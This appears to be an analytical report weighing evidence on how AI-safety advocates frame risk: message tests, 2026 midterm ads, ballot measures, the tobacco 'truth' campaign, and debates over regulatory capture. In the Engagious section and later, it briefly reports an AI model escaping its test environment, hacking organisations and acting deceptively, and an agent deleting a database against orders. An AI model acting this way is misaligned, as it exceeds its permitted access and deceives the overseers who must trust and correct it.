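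Mentioning dependence on America made people keener on British AI, which could mean more AI development and not necessarily more regulation. The result is therefore less encouraging for campaigns against American technology firms than it looks. A chart in Diffusion's edition describes the question as one about strong laws to regulate AI, but the chart's figures match those for the question about British capabilities, so the label is almost certainly a mistake.

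Diffusion also asked people the same policy questions before and after giving them information about how favourably people view AI companies. The lead for giving government the power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems grew from 57 points to 62. Diffusion describes no comparison group that answered twice without the information. The lead for opposing a national digital ID also grew by five points, even though that policy has much less to do with AI companies, so asking the questions again may have produced some of the change.

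Experiments that the FrameWorks Institute published in 2026 came closer to testing whether it matters which human culprit a message blames. Two of the messages called the system rigged in very similar words, but one blamed the rich and powerful and the other blamed big corporations. The institute's graphs show no results for either message.

The institute published one result about power. Some participants read that AI "echoes" society's biases, and others read a version in which AI also echoes the interests of powerful people. Compared with reading nothing, the first version increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which could easily be due to chance, and the second increased it by 6.5%, which was statistically significant. Mentioning power may have made the message work better, but the institute doesn't report whether the two versions differed significantly. It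 also tested the same addition with the word "amplify" but published no comparison. Even if the effect is real, it concerns people's understanding of bias.

### Warnings about runaway AI

The British survey also tested a message about machines getting out of control. Respondents used a dial to rate five recorded messages from 0 to 100 while each one played, then gave each an overall rating. The table shows the overall ratings.

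| Message | Who or what is to blame | Proposed remedy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Technology firms led by US billionaires | Consent and payment for creators | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Nobody in particular | A body that can test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Global corporations | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Runaway AI | Safeguards that keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
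| Innovation and growth | Nobody | Flexible rules based on risk | 67.1 |

Diffusion concludes that a message's success depends most on whether it has a specific culprit, a concrete harm and a clear remedy, but the five messages differ in too many other ways to show this. The regulator message has no culprit, yet it scored slightly higher than the workers message, which has an obvious one. The message about runaway AI came fourth, but it scored only five points below the top message and well above the neutral point of 50.

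The dial readings are also hard to interpret. When the copyright recording called the companies' behaviour "robbery", the average reading rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds, and Diffusion treats this as evidence of persuasion. When the workers recording accused corporations of replacing British workers and pocketing the profits, the dial fell below 50 in two of the six groups. Diffusion says the attack still worked as intended, because people were objecting to what the corporations might do. That may be true, but if both a rise and a fall count as success, the dial can't show that attacking a villain has failed.

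The message about runaway AI averaged 53.9 after ten seconds, the lowest of the five. In focus groups in April 2026, some people rejected the idea. One woman called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the worries about computers in the year 2000. Another thought people could just pull out the plug. The message's much higher rating after the recording suggests that people find the argument more convincing when they have time to consider it, and a short advert gives them little time.

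Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with Americans, split into separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, in late July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

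Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have doubted the motives of people who sell AI while warning about it, though liberals had the same reason for doubt. Or conservatives may have been more comfortable with AI to begin with. In the Rutgers poll from the same summer, Republicans had more confidence in AI than Democrats did.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

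Engagious's test is the best sign so far that a story about autonomous AI failure can win over sceptical people, but it is far from a controlled comparison because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people stupid with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had mentioned science fiction. Engagious does not publish any scores, the number of participants or who paid for the research.

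People who heard the story learned both that a model had escaped and that it belonged to OpenAI, so the groups can't show whether the machine or the company horrified them more. Engagious also recommends following the story with the argument that regulation is necessary because the leading companies aren't taking safety seriously.

Timing still matters when interpreting the other tests. Existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking in October 2025, and the British focus groups laughed off loss of control in April 2026, both before the escape was widely known. Engagious had similar trouble with conservatives in July but much less in August, which suggests that the earlier results may have reflected a lack of examples as much as the theme itself. Checking this would require repeating the MaxDiff test.

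### Support without fear

Engagious' most useful finding for policy came from the first round, before it introduced the incident. Participants supported all six of the policies it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI labs would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a way to turn off their AI in a crisis.
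- The US would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

The first three are forms of lab oversight and the fourth is a compute control, which the other message tests don't cover. If people supported these policies while dismissing the catastrophe, then making the catastrophe plausible may have added little support. The incident clearly changed what people believed, but Engagious doesn't report that it changed which policies they wanted. Support was already so broad that a ceiling effect would have made any change hard to see.

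Fear might matter more for stricter policies. Someone can want incident reports just because they seem sensible, but would probably need to take the danger seriously before supporting a ban on more powerful systems. Engagious didn't test a ban.

The wording of the policies seems to have mattered to conservatives, who were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. They also worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Concern about China gave people a reason to support export controls but also made them hesitate about rules at home.

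### Whether blame makes people give up

A message can convince people both that a problem exists and that nobody will fix it. *UK Compass* argues that stories about machines are especially likely to do this. Its lead author read transcripts from 48 focus-group participants and traced how each person moved from a topic, such as ChatGPT, to a feeling and then to something they valued. Thirteen participants thought institutions could still act on AI, nine had given up hope of this, and 26 expressed both views.

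People who had given up tended to talk about AI itself, about machines "outrunning us" and about dread, while people who still believed in action talked more about the rich and powerful and about industry writing its own rules. The report therefore advises campaigners never to describe AI as the one doing something, and to name the billionaires first.

The report bases this strong advice on only nine people. The author alone decided who had given up, using AI only to check the work. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already think nothing can stop AI will naturally talk about unstoppable machines. The report never compared a message in which a machine acts with the same message in which a company acts. Hou and colleagues made a similar comparison using thousands of words of news articles, and the wording made little difference to how readers assigned responsibility.

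Blaming the powerful can also lead to despair. *Talking about wealth inequality*, from the British anti-poverty charity JRF, warns that telling people the system is rigged can make them fatalistic and less willing to take part in democracy. This research is about wealth, not AI, but Blue Rose's populist message and FrameWorks Institute's messages about corporations use the same idea. JRF had more success when it began with specific ways people gain or use extreme wealth badly, and only then connected these to the wider system.

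The American focus groups fit JRF's warning better than they fit the British report's theory. After hearing about a machine that escaped its makers' control, people were still open to specific rules. Some liberals doubted the rules would work because they expected companies to ignore them or government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her pessimism was about people, and a campaign attacking both companies and politicians might have deepened it.

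### Who ran the tests and what they measured

The organisations behind these tests had different aims, and they measured different things.

| Test | Who ran it | Participants | What the published results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | A firm that tests messages for Democrats | Not published for the videos | Change in support for Democrats |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | AI-risk campaigners, a campaign agency and a think tank | 1,063 Americans | Which message would most make people act |
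| Engagious | A research firm with an unnamed client, if any | Focus groups of unknown size | Reactions to scripts and policies |
| FrameWorks Institute | A nonprofit that advises advocates | 7,867 Americans | Understanding of AI and its biases |
| *UK Compass* | Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with YouGov collecting the data | 2,774 British adults after weighting | How persuasive people found each message |

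The published results usually suit the organisation that published them. A firm working for Democrats found that economic populism helps Democrats, and an institute that wants people to think about social power found that mentioning power helps. This can happen without cheating, because an organisation chooses which messages to write, writes its favourites with more care, and decides which results to publish.

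Results that go against an organisation's interests deserve more weight. Engagious reported that its first script failed with half of its audience. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent AI catastrophes, so they presumably wanted warnings about catastrophe to work, but the warnings did not. Their finding that messages about jobs do well is also easier to believe because other organisations with different aims and methods found the same. Messages about greed had mixed results. They did well when a script combined greed with job losses or the theft of artists' work, and poorly when they were about inequality in general.

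None of the five organizations published a comparison of support for an AI law between people who saw a message about company greed and people who saw no message. FrameWorks Institute collected the data needed for this comparison. Blue Rose already measures people's opinions after showing them videos, so it could make the comparison by adding a question about safety testing to its next survey.

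## Blaming the industry in real campaigns

In a real campaign, voters can ignore a message or hear its opponents' reply. More than 100 Democratic campaigns ran adverts about technology companies before the November 2026 US midterms. The party did very well, but no study seems to have isolated how many votes the adverts won. The evidence on tobacco is better, because researchers spent years following a campaign that blamed cigarette companies.

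### The villains in fundraising emails

Campaigns constantly test which fundraising emails people open and which bring in donations, so the emails are a good guide to what a party's supporters want to hear. A newsletter article, Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, analyses about 280,000 emails that candidates have sent since 2017.

In 2026, about 0.7% of Democratic emails were about AI, three times the share a year earlier. Around 15% mentioned billionaires, almost always to attack them. That is about 20 times the share about AI, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the article seems to count any email that mentions a billionaire but only emails that are substantively about AI.

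The 2026 data include only 73 AI emails, out of an implied total of roughly 10,400 Democratic emails. At the previous year's rate, the same total would have included about 24, and a few keen senders could produce a rise of that size. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, mentioned AI in more than 7% of her emails. But nearly 40% of the Democrats in Congress who send these emails mentioned AI at least once. The archive misses some politicians, and the method of sorting senders by party is imperfect.

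Billionaires took a while to become a standard target. They appeared in about 14% of Democratic emails at a peak in 2019, when Warren and Bernie Sanders were running for president, and in only 4% or 5% during Joe Biden's presidency. The share passed 20% in early 2025, after technology executives sat in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration. The author thinks AI may now be where billionaires were in 2019.

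The author read all 73 AI emails and then had Anthropic's model Claude Fable sort them by topic. Sixty-three presented AI as a threat. The largest group, at 26%, was about money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centres and their energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth, at 12%. The author concludes that AI is entering Democratic politics as "the newest thing the billionaires are building", not as a safety issue. The autonomous-failure frame rarely appears in the emails.

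Jobs came fourth, which is surprising because messages about jobs beat messages about inequality when Trippenbach and colleagues tested them on the public. The most likely reason is that the emails go to committed supporters, who already dislike billionaires and are willing to donate to oppose them. A message that raises money from these supporters might have no effect on undecided voters.

Anger at an industry can also fade without producing a law. Around 2021, Republican emails attacking technology companies over social media censorship peaked at almost the level of the Democrats' recent attacks on Elon Musk. The emails became less frequent over the next few years, and the author says Republican opposition never turned into a clear policy agenda.

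### What voters hear in "losing control"

A volunteer for Alex Bores had more success with warnings about AI itself. Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress in 2026. In *voters are surprisingly open to talking about ai risk*, the volunteer reports that over about five shifts in the district, about 90% of the voters they talked to stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer had never seen this with any other issue in roughly 160 hours of canvassing since 2020.

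The volunteer told voters that "we could lose control over it", but also that the labs don't know how their own systems work and are going too fast "with no regard for safety". This mixed account blames both the machines and the companies, so even if the conversations changed people's minds, we can't tell which kind of blame persuaded them.

One reader replied that voters had misunderstood the phrase "loss of control". The reader argued that most hostility to AI is about how large companies, governments and employers use it. Ordinary people have no control over any of these, so that is what they take the phrase to mean, and most would not think of an AI taking over the world unless they were talking about films. Another reader said that, in their experience, people mainly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, though they treat the first question as more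 serious.

The volunteer answered that the misunderstanding may not matter much. Someone who worries about her employer's software and someone who worries about extinction can both vote for a candidate who wants safety testing. This works as long as the policy helps with both worries. A law that stopped bosses from using AI to monitor staff would help only with the first.

*101 humans of new york on the risks of ai*, an amateur survey, offers a little support for the idea that the word "control" confuses people. The survey covered 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them questioned on their doorsteps. When asked about politicians who wanted "controls on developing more powerful AI", at least one person thought the politicians would control the AIs themselves. But when the surveyor described superhuman AI becoming too powerful for humans to control, almost everyone was worried.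 People may care about both kinds of control and understand the word in whichever sense the speaker makes clearer. This ambiguity also makes polls harder to interpret, including the AI Policy Institute's finding that 84% of voters saw a serious risk of losing control of AI.

The canvassing report is anecdotal evidence from a volunteer who wanted Bores to win. The volunteer mostly talked to people who had already stopped to read a flyer, and judged whether a conversation was persuasive partly by guessing how much it had changed the person's vote. The volunteer limits the main conclusion to college-educated voters.

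Bores lost the primary in June. The result says little about the message, because so much money was involved. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that two networks of AI super PACs spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. (Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.)

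### Attack adverts in the midterms

*The AI Election* (2026) found adverts about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor. Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns. Tech Oversight, which published the report, is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to take on the technology industry. It puts spending on the adverts at about $60 million and says Democrats and their allies ran only two adverts mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

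The group searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". Its published list doesn't include "artificial intelligence", so the search could miss an advert about runaway AI and include one about police cameras. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, though a few candidates warned about the dangers of AI.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes two candidates who attacked senators over data centres. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown said that Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires" building a data centre. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the data centre than about people's living expenses. Brown and Andrews both won. Their adverts fit the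 corporate-greed frame only loosely, because the harm they describe is high electricity bills rather than unsafe AI systems.

Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, used something closer to the mixed account. In his victory speech, he said that "the titans of Silicon Valley" were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that their own AI might cause human extinction (Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*).

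One set of adverts was about AI regulation itself. A Democratic group called Tomorrow Together attacked four House Republicans for voting in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. The group spent $4 million, according to Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*. In polls the group had commissioned, voters in each of the four districts trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points.

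All four Republicans lost. But the campaign became public on October 29, five days before the election, and all four held competitive seats that they could have lost anyway in a bad year for their party.

### Why the results don't show that the attacks worked

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all six people targeted by Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five targeted by a similar group, Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted Husted, so the total is ten people.

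Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing. The swing can't explain why the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost, but a single race is weak evidence.

Public First provides a more useful comparison. This network, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, wants binding safety rules for AI labs and supports candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. The main exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won even though an advert had attacked him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. Party seems to have mattered far more than backing AI safety, which should have helped more of the Republicans win if it attracted a lot of votes. However, the losing Republicans might have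 lost by even more without the network's help.

Newsweek makes the stronger claim that the politicians who had done most to speed up AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it lists as defeated were "AI boosters". That count doesn't support the claim unless boosters were a smaller share of the House Republicans who won. If they also made up 87% of the winners, boosters lost at the same rate as other House Republicans.

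Candidates also chose whether to attack the industry. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that in September, consultants in three of the closest House races were telling Democrats to avoid AI regulation in case technology groups spent heavily against them. Candidates who ignored such advice may have had less to fear.

How much voters said AI had influenced their vote depended on the question. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1%, when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked what had driven people's votes. Both results can be true, because AI can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main one.

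An issue may be a major reason for someone's vote without changing it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community and still voted mainly for Republicans. Frustration with Trump is also an obvious rival explanation for the Democrats' success. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), the AP Voter Poll found that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by him.

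### Votes on data centres and billionaires

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters want, because people can support a measure without switching parties. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's side won only one of the 41 contests, in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

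The measures don't show whom voters blamed. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI, as well as the usual complaints about bills and water, affected how people saw the data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, some participants called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Places that held a vote may also have had more opposition to begin with.

California's Proposition 40, which would have put a 5% tax on people and trusts with assets above $1 billion, tested opinion of billionaires more directly. Curi reports that it appeared to be heading for defeat the morning after the election, in one of the country's most Democratic states. Technology leaders paid for a large campaign against it, and prominent Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, also opposed it. The proposition wasn't about AI, and people can want to restrain billionaires but think this tax is a bad way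 to do it. Still, it shows that popular anger at the rich doesn't guarantee votes for a specific law when opponents can fund a campaign against it.

The election is too recent to have produced state or federal laws. According to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), the governors-elect of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised to halt data centre construction, but they don't take office until January 2027.

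The Texas plan could do the most to limit computing power, because the state accounts for 41% of the new US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, wants to halt data-centre construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. These issues have little to do with how dangerous an AI system is, so construction could resume without any safety testing of AI systems.

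Supporters of AI regulation had already won an important vote in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill after complaints from both parties. Curi doesn't say which arguments persuaded the senators, so the vote can't be credited to either frame.

### How the "truth" campaign blamed cigarette companies

In 1998, 46 US states and the five largest American cigarette manufacturers reached a legal settlement. Some of the settlement money funded a nonprofit, now called Truth Initiative, which ran a national advertising campaign called "truth" for people aged 12 to 17. Campaigns like "truth" told teenagers that cigarette companies were lying to them and recruiting them to replace customers who had died, instead of warning them that smoking is unhealthy.

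The campaign's most famous result, that it stopped about 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004, comes from a study by Farrelly and colleagues, which followed people from 1997 to 2004 who were 12 to 17 at the start. The claim has become firmer as others have repeated it, with the figure changing from an upper limit to a minimum. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, says the campaign "may have" prevented "as many as" 450,000 young people from starting. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* says it prevented "more than 450,000" from doing so.

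The second paper also reports that the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who smoked fell from 23% when the campaign began to 9% in 2013. Higher cigarette taxes and bans on smoking in public places probably also contributed to the decline.

Another study in the review, by Hersey and colleagues, compared young adults in states that ran aggressive campaigns against the tobacco industry with those in states that ran none. The odds of believing that cigarette companies lie were 1.6 times as high in the campaign states. If half of young adults in the other states believed this, about 62% would believe it in the campaign states. The odds of believing that companies deny cigarettes are addictive were twice as high in the campaign states as in the others.

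Young adults with negative beliefs about the companies tended to have more negative attitudes to the industry, and those who did had generally progressed less far towards regular smoking. Advocates of the corporate-greed frame hope for this sequence, in which a message lowers people's opinions of the companies and they then act differently. But nobody assigned the campaigns to states at random. States that dislike the tobacco industry may be more willing to pay for adverts against it, and smokers may think better of the companies because they smoke.

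### Blaming the company or warning about the product

The tobacco company Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which allows a rough comparison. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed young people over time and recorded which campaign they had seen.

Young people who had seen "truth" ads were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether or not their earlier beliefs had put them at high risk of smoking. Seeing "Think. Don't Smoke" ads was associated with stronger anti-smoking beliefs only among low-risk youth, most of whom presumably needed little persuading.

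Blaming an industry seemed to reach people who weren't already sympathetic, which is encouraging for AI advocates. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blame. The two campaigns also differed in style, and a cigarette company had little reason to make an advert that would lose it customers. Teenagers who remember an advert may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

Smoking rose among older teenagers in Florida after the state's own "truth" campaign ended, which suggests that such messages need repeating. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys of 12-to-17-year-olds from 1998 to 2001, while the campaign was running, with surveys in 2004 and 2006. Each survey had about 1,800 participants. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over.

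One possible reason for the rise is that the message lasted quite well in the people who heard it but never reached those who came next. People who were 16 or 17 in 2004 had been 13 or 14 in 2001, old enough to have seen the adverts as teenagers, but those who were 16 or 17 in 2006 had been only 11 or 12. Other changes in Florida could also explain the rise.

### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

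These evaluations measured smoking and beliefs, not support for tobacco laws. A teenager who feels manipulated by a tobacco company can respond by refusing a cigarette. Someone who feels manipulated by an AI company can stop using its chatbot, but that won't get the company's next model tested. To get that, he has to support a law requiring tests and care enough to vote for it or contact his representative.

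The national campaign began only after the states had sued the tobacco companies and won a settlement, which paid for the adverts. The campaign therefore can't show that blaming an industry helps to defeat it in court or in Congress. AI advocates would be blaming AI companies before winning such a victory, and without the companies' money.

By 1998, the harm from smoking was also well established. A campaign that accuses companies of hiding a danger needs the public to accept that the danger exists. Advocates can point to real harms from AI, such as deleted databases and hacked companies, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, as some campaigns warn.

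AI executives have also behaved differently from tobacco executives. In Hersey and colleagues' study, the states differed most on the belief that tobacco companies deny cigarettes are addictive. Several heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could be catastrophic, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding the danger. In his line about bunkers, Ossoff instead accuses them of knowing about the danger and carrying on.

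Finally, nobody thought that cigarettes could act on their own. People could blame the company for selling cigarettes or smokers for buying them, and "truth" only had to shift blame from smokers to the company. Even conclusive evidence that "truth" worked would therefore not show whether blaming AI companies persuades more people than warning them that the machines could get out of control.

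## What the evidence implies for AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates have to choose their messages before anyone has shown which frame works better. They disagree about whom to blame, and some doubt they should try to rouse the public at all.

### The case for blaming companies

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the views of Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First. McCoy says that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but issues such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", and he thinks that people who fear extinction are already fighting the same disease, though they describe it differently.

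Most Americans already distrust AI companies' leaders, so campaigners who blame the companies don't need to create that distrust and can't add much to it. Bullock and colleagues' survey also gives little reason to think that more distrust would greatly increase support for slowing or banning AI.

A company is also a practical target, because a court can make it pay and a regulator can inspect it. But that is true whether voters blame companies or machines, because even an AI agent that deletes a database against orders was made by a company.

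Finally, people can believe that a company cut corners without believing that software can act on its own. Blaming companies should help persuade people who dismiss runaway AI as scaremongering. The benefit is limited because large majorities of Americans already tell pollsters that they worry about losing control of AI.

### The case for warning about the machines

Many safety researchers talk about machines escaping control because they consider it the gravest danger. Transformer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, who expects everyone to die "if somebody builds a too-powerful AI, under present conditions". His argument applies whatever the builder's motives, even if the builder is a charity.

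OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now say something similar. In a memo quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they warn that even "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. If they are right, a story about greed leaves out the possibility that a company could behave well, succeed at everything it tried to do, and still cause a catastrophe.

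The evidence is mixed on whether the warning works as a message. Perceived risk had the strongest link with support for bans, but Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous hardly changed that support, and extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's message test. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, puts some of the blame on style. He thinks sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and made a backlash inevitable. He has an interest in calmer critics, but Engagious' focus groups also responded better to an account of a real incident than to executives' warnings.

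Whether advocates should blame companies or machines depends partly on the law they want. Most people already support outside testing and incident reports, so neither argument is likely to add much support for those. Blaming companies is a natural argument for liability, but a poor one for halting the development of more powerful systems, because it implies that better managers could make the technology safe, which gives people little reason to stop it.

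### Support for the wrong laws

Anger at AI companies may produce laws unrelated to dangerous AI. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television one week in September that AI companies were responsible for making their systems safe, but the AI bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for a substation.

Blue Rose Research's populist script had the same weakness, since it promised guaranteed jobs and income protection but no safety testing. *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that most people who protest about AI or regulate it will care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and political agendas. According to Transformer, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht similarly thinks that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints about AI would become an "omnicause" and drop extinction risk. He also thinks that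 measures that attract many supporters, such as halting data centres, aren't necessarily good policy.

McCoy replies that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that whichever groups turn up organised will shape the result. That is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't show that safety advocates would get what they want from a coalition in which they are a small minority.

Campaigners could reduce the problem by naming the law they want in their adverts. An advert that accuses a company of skipping safety tests can ask for compulsory safety tests, whereas one about electricity bills leads most naturally to a demand for cheaper electricity. This seems sensible, but nobody has published a test of whether people angered by an advert become more likely to support the law it names.

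### A partisan issue

Attacks on billionaires are a staple of Democratic fundraising, so a campaign built on them could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. The climate movement ran into a similar problem in the US, where one party ended up largely against it. This happened even though Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the movement with uniting a patchwork of groups by connecting immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, with the long-term danger.

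In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht predicts that safety advocates will make the policy debate worse if they try to create a popular movement. He thinks their main assets are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. The public's support is worth protecting because few issues start with so small a gap between Democrats and Republicans.

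However, dislike of technology companies isn't confined to the left. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wants to make them liable for attacks by their AI agents. Blue Rose's survey also found that Democratic and Republican voters differed much less on whether AI companies should pay for lost jobs than on whether the elite has rigged the country. Advocates can therefore accuse a company of a specific failure without making a broader argument about the rich.

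### Trust in better companies

If corporate greed is what makes AI dangerous, a more conscientious company sounds like the solution. Amodei (2026) comes close to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

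Politicians can also use corporate responsibility as a reason to do nothing, as Johnson did when he said that safety was the companies' job. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who had designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach, told him to go ahead and stop pretending that he needed permission. The big labs then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By the start of December, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws or real enforcement.

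Advocates can blame competition instead of bad character. Karpf (2026) makes this easier to argue in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because he believes Amodei's concern is sincere but still "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". If a sincere executive behaves this way, replacing the greedy ones won't be enough, and every company needs the same binding rules. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

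This answer works well for tests and audits but less well against Yudkowsky's argument. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, a company could lose control of one even if every company obeyed the law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators serve the companies they should restrain. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Amodei's November 2026 proposals of this. Amodei wanted legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

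Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a rule requiring testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, which was earning revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion in August, would spend about 0.03% of that on compliance, but a startup with $20 million in revenue would have to spend all of it and would close.

Amodei had already answered a version of this charge in August. He said that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, but concedes that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

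The disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said in October that some ideas in a bill written by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold he expected most of Silicon Valley to cross eventually. Legislators could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But exempting smaller models carries safety risks, since people can download some of them and customise them in ways that leave few guardrails.

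Other parts of Amodei's plan don't look much like regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing any weakening of liability and saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the reverse. Still, Amodei wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". A critic could fairly point out that this negligence standard suits a careful AI company better than strict liability would.

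In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The charge is awkward for advocates because it turns both frames against them: it portrays the company as greedy and the danger from machines as made up. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports, however, that Sacks allowed in March that Anthropic's motives might be ideological instead.

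Critics on the left make a similar charge but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, and he doubts that evaluators working inside a lab could stay independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the lab staff beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. He wants government enforcement, as in banking. A legal requirement for evaluators, which Amodei proposed in November, would meet part of this objection, but somebody other than the labs would still have to pay the evaluators.

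The charge might not reduce public support much, since Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cared far more about a proposal's purpose than about whether technology firms had written it. But a real opponent would describe the firms far less neutrally than the researchers did. Curi (2026) also reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials see the current AI leaders as a political liability.

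Advocates who take no money from AI companies are therefore better placed to argue for these laws, especially if they say where they want stricter rules than the companies do. A group like Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, will find the charge harder to rebut.

### Starting with familiar harms

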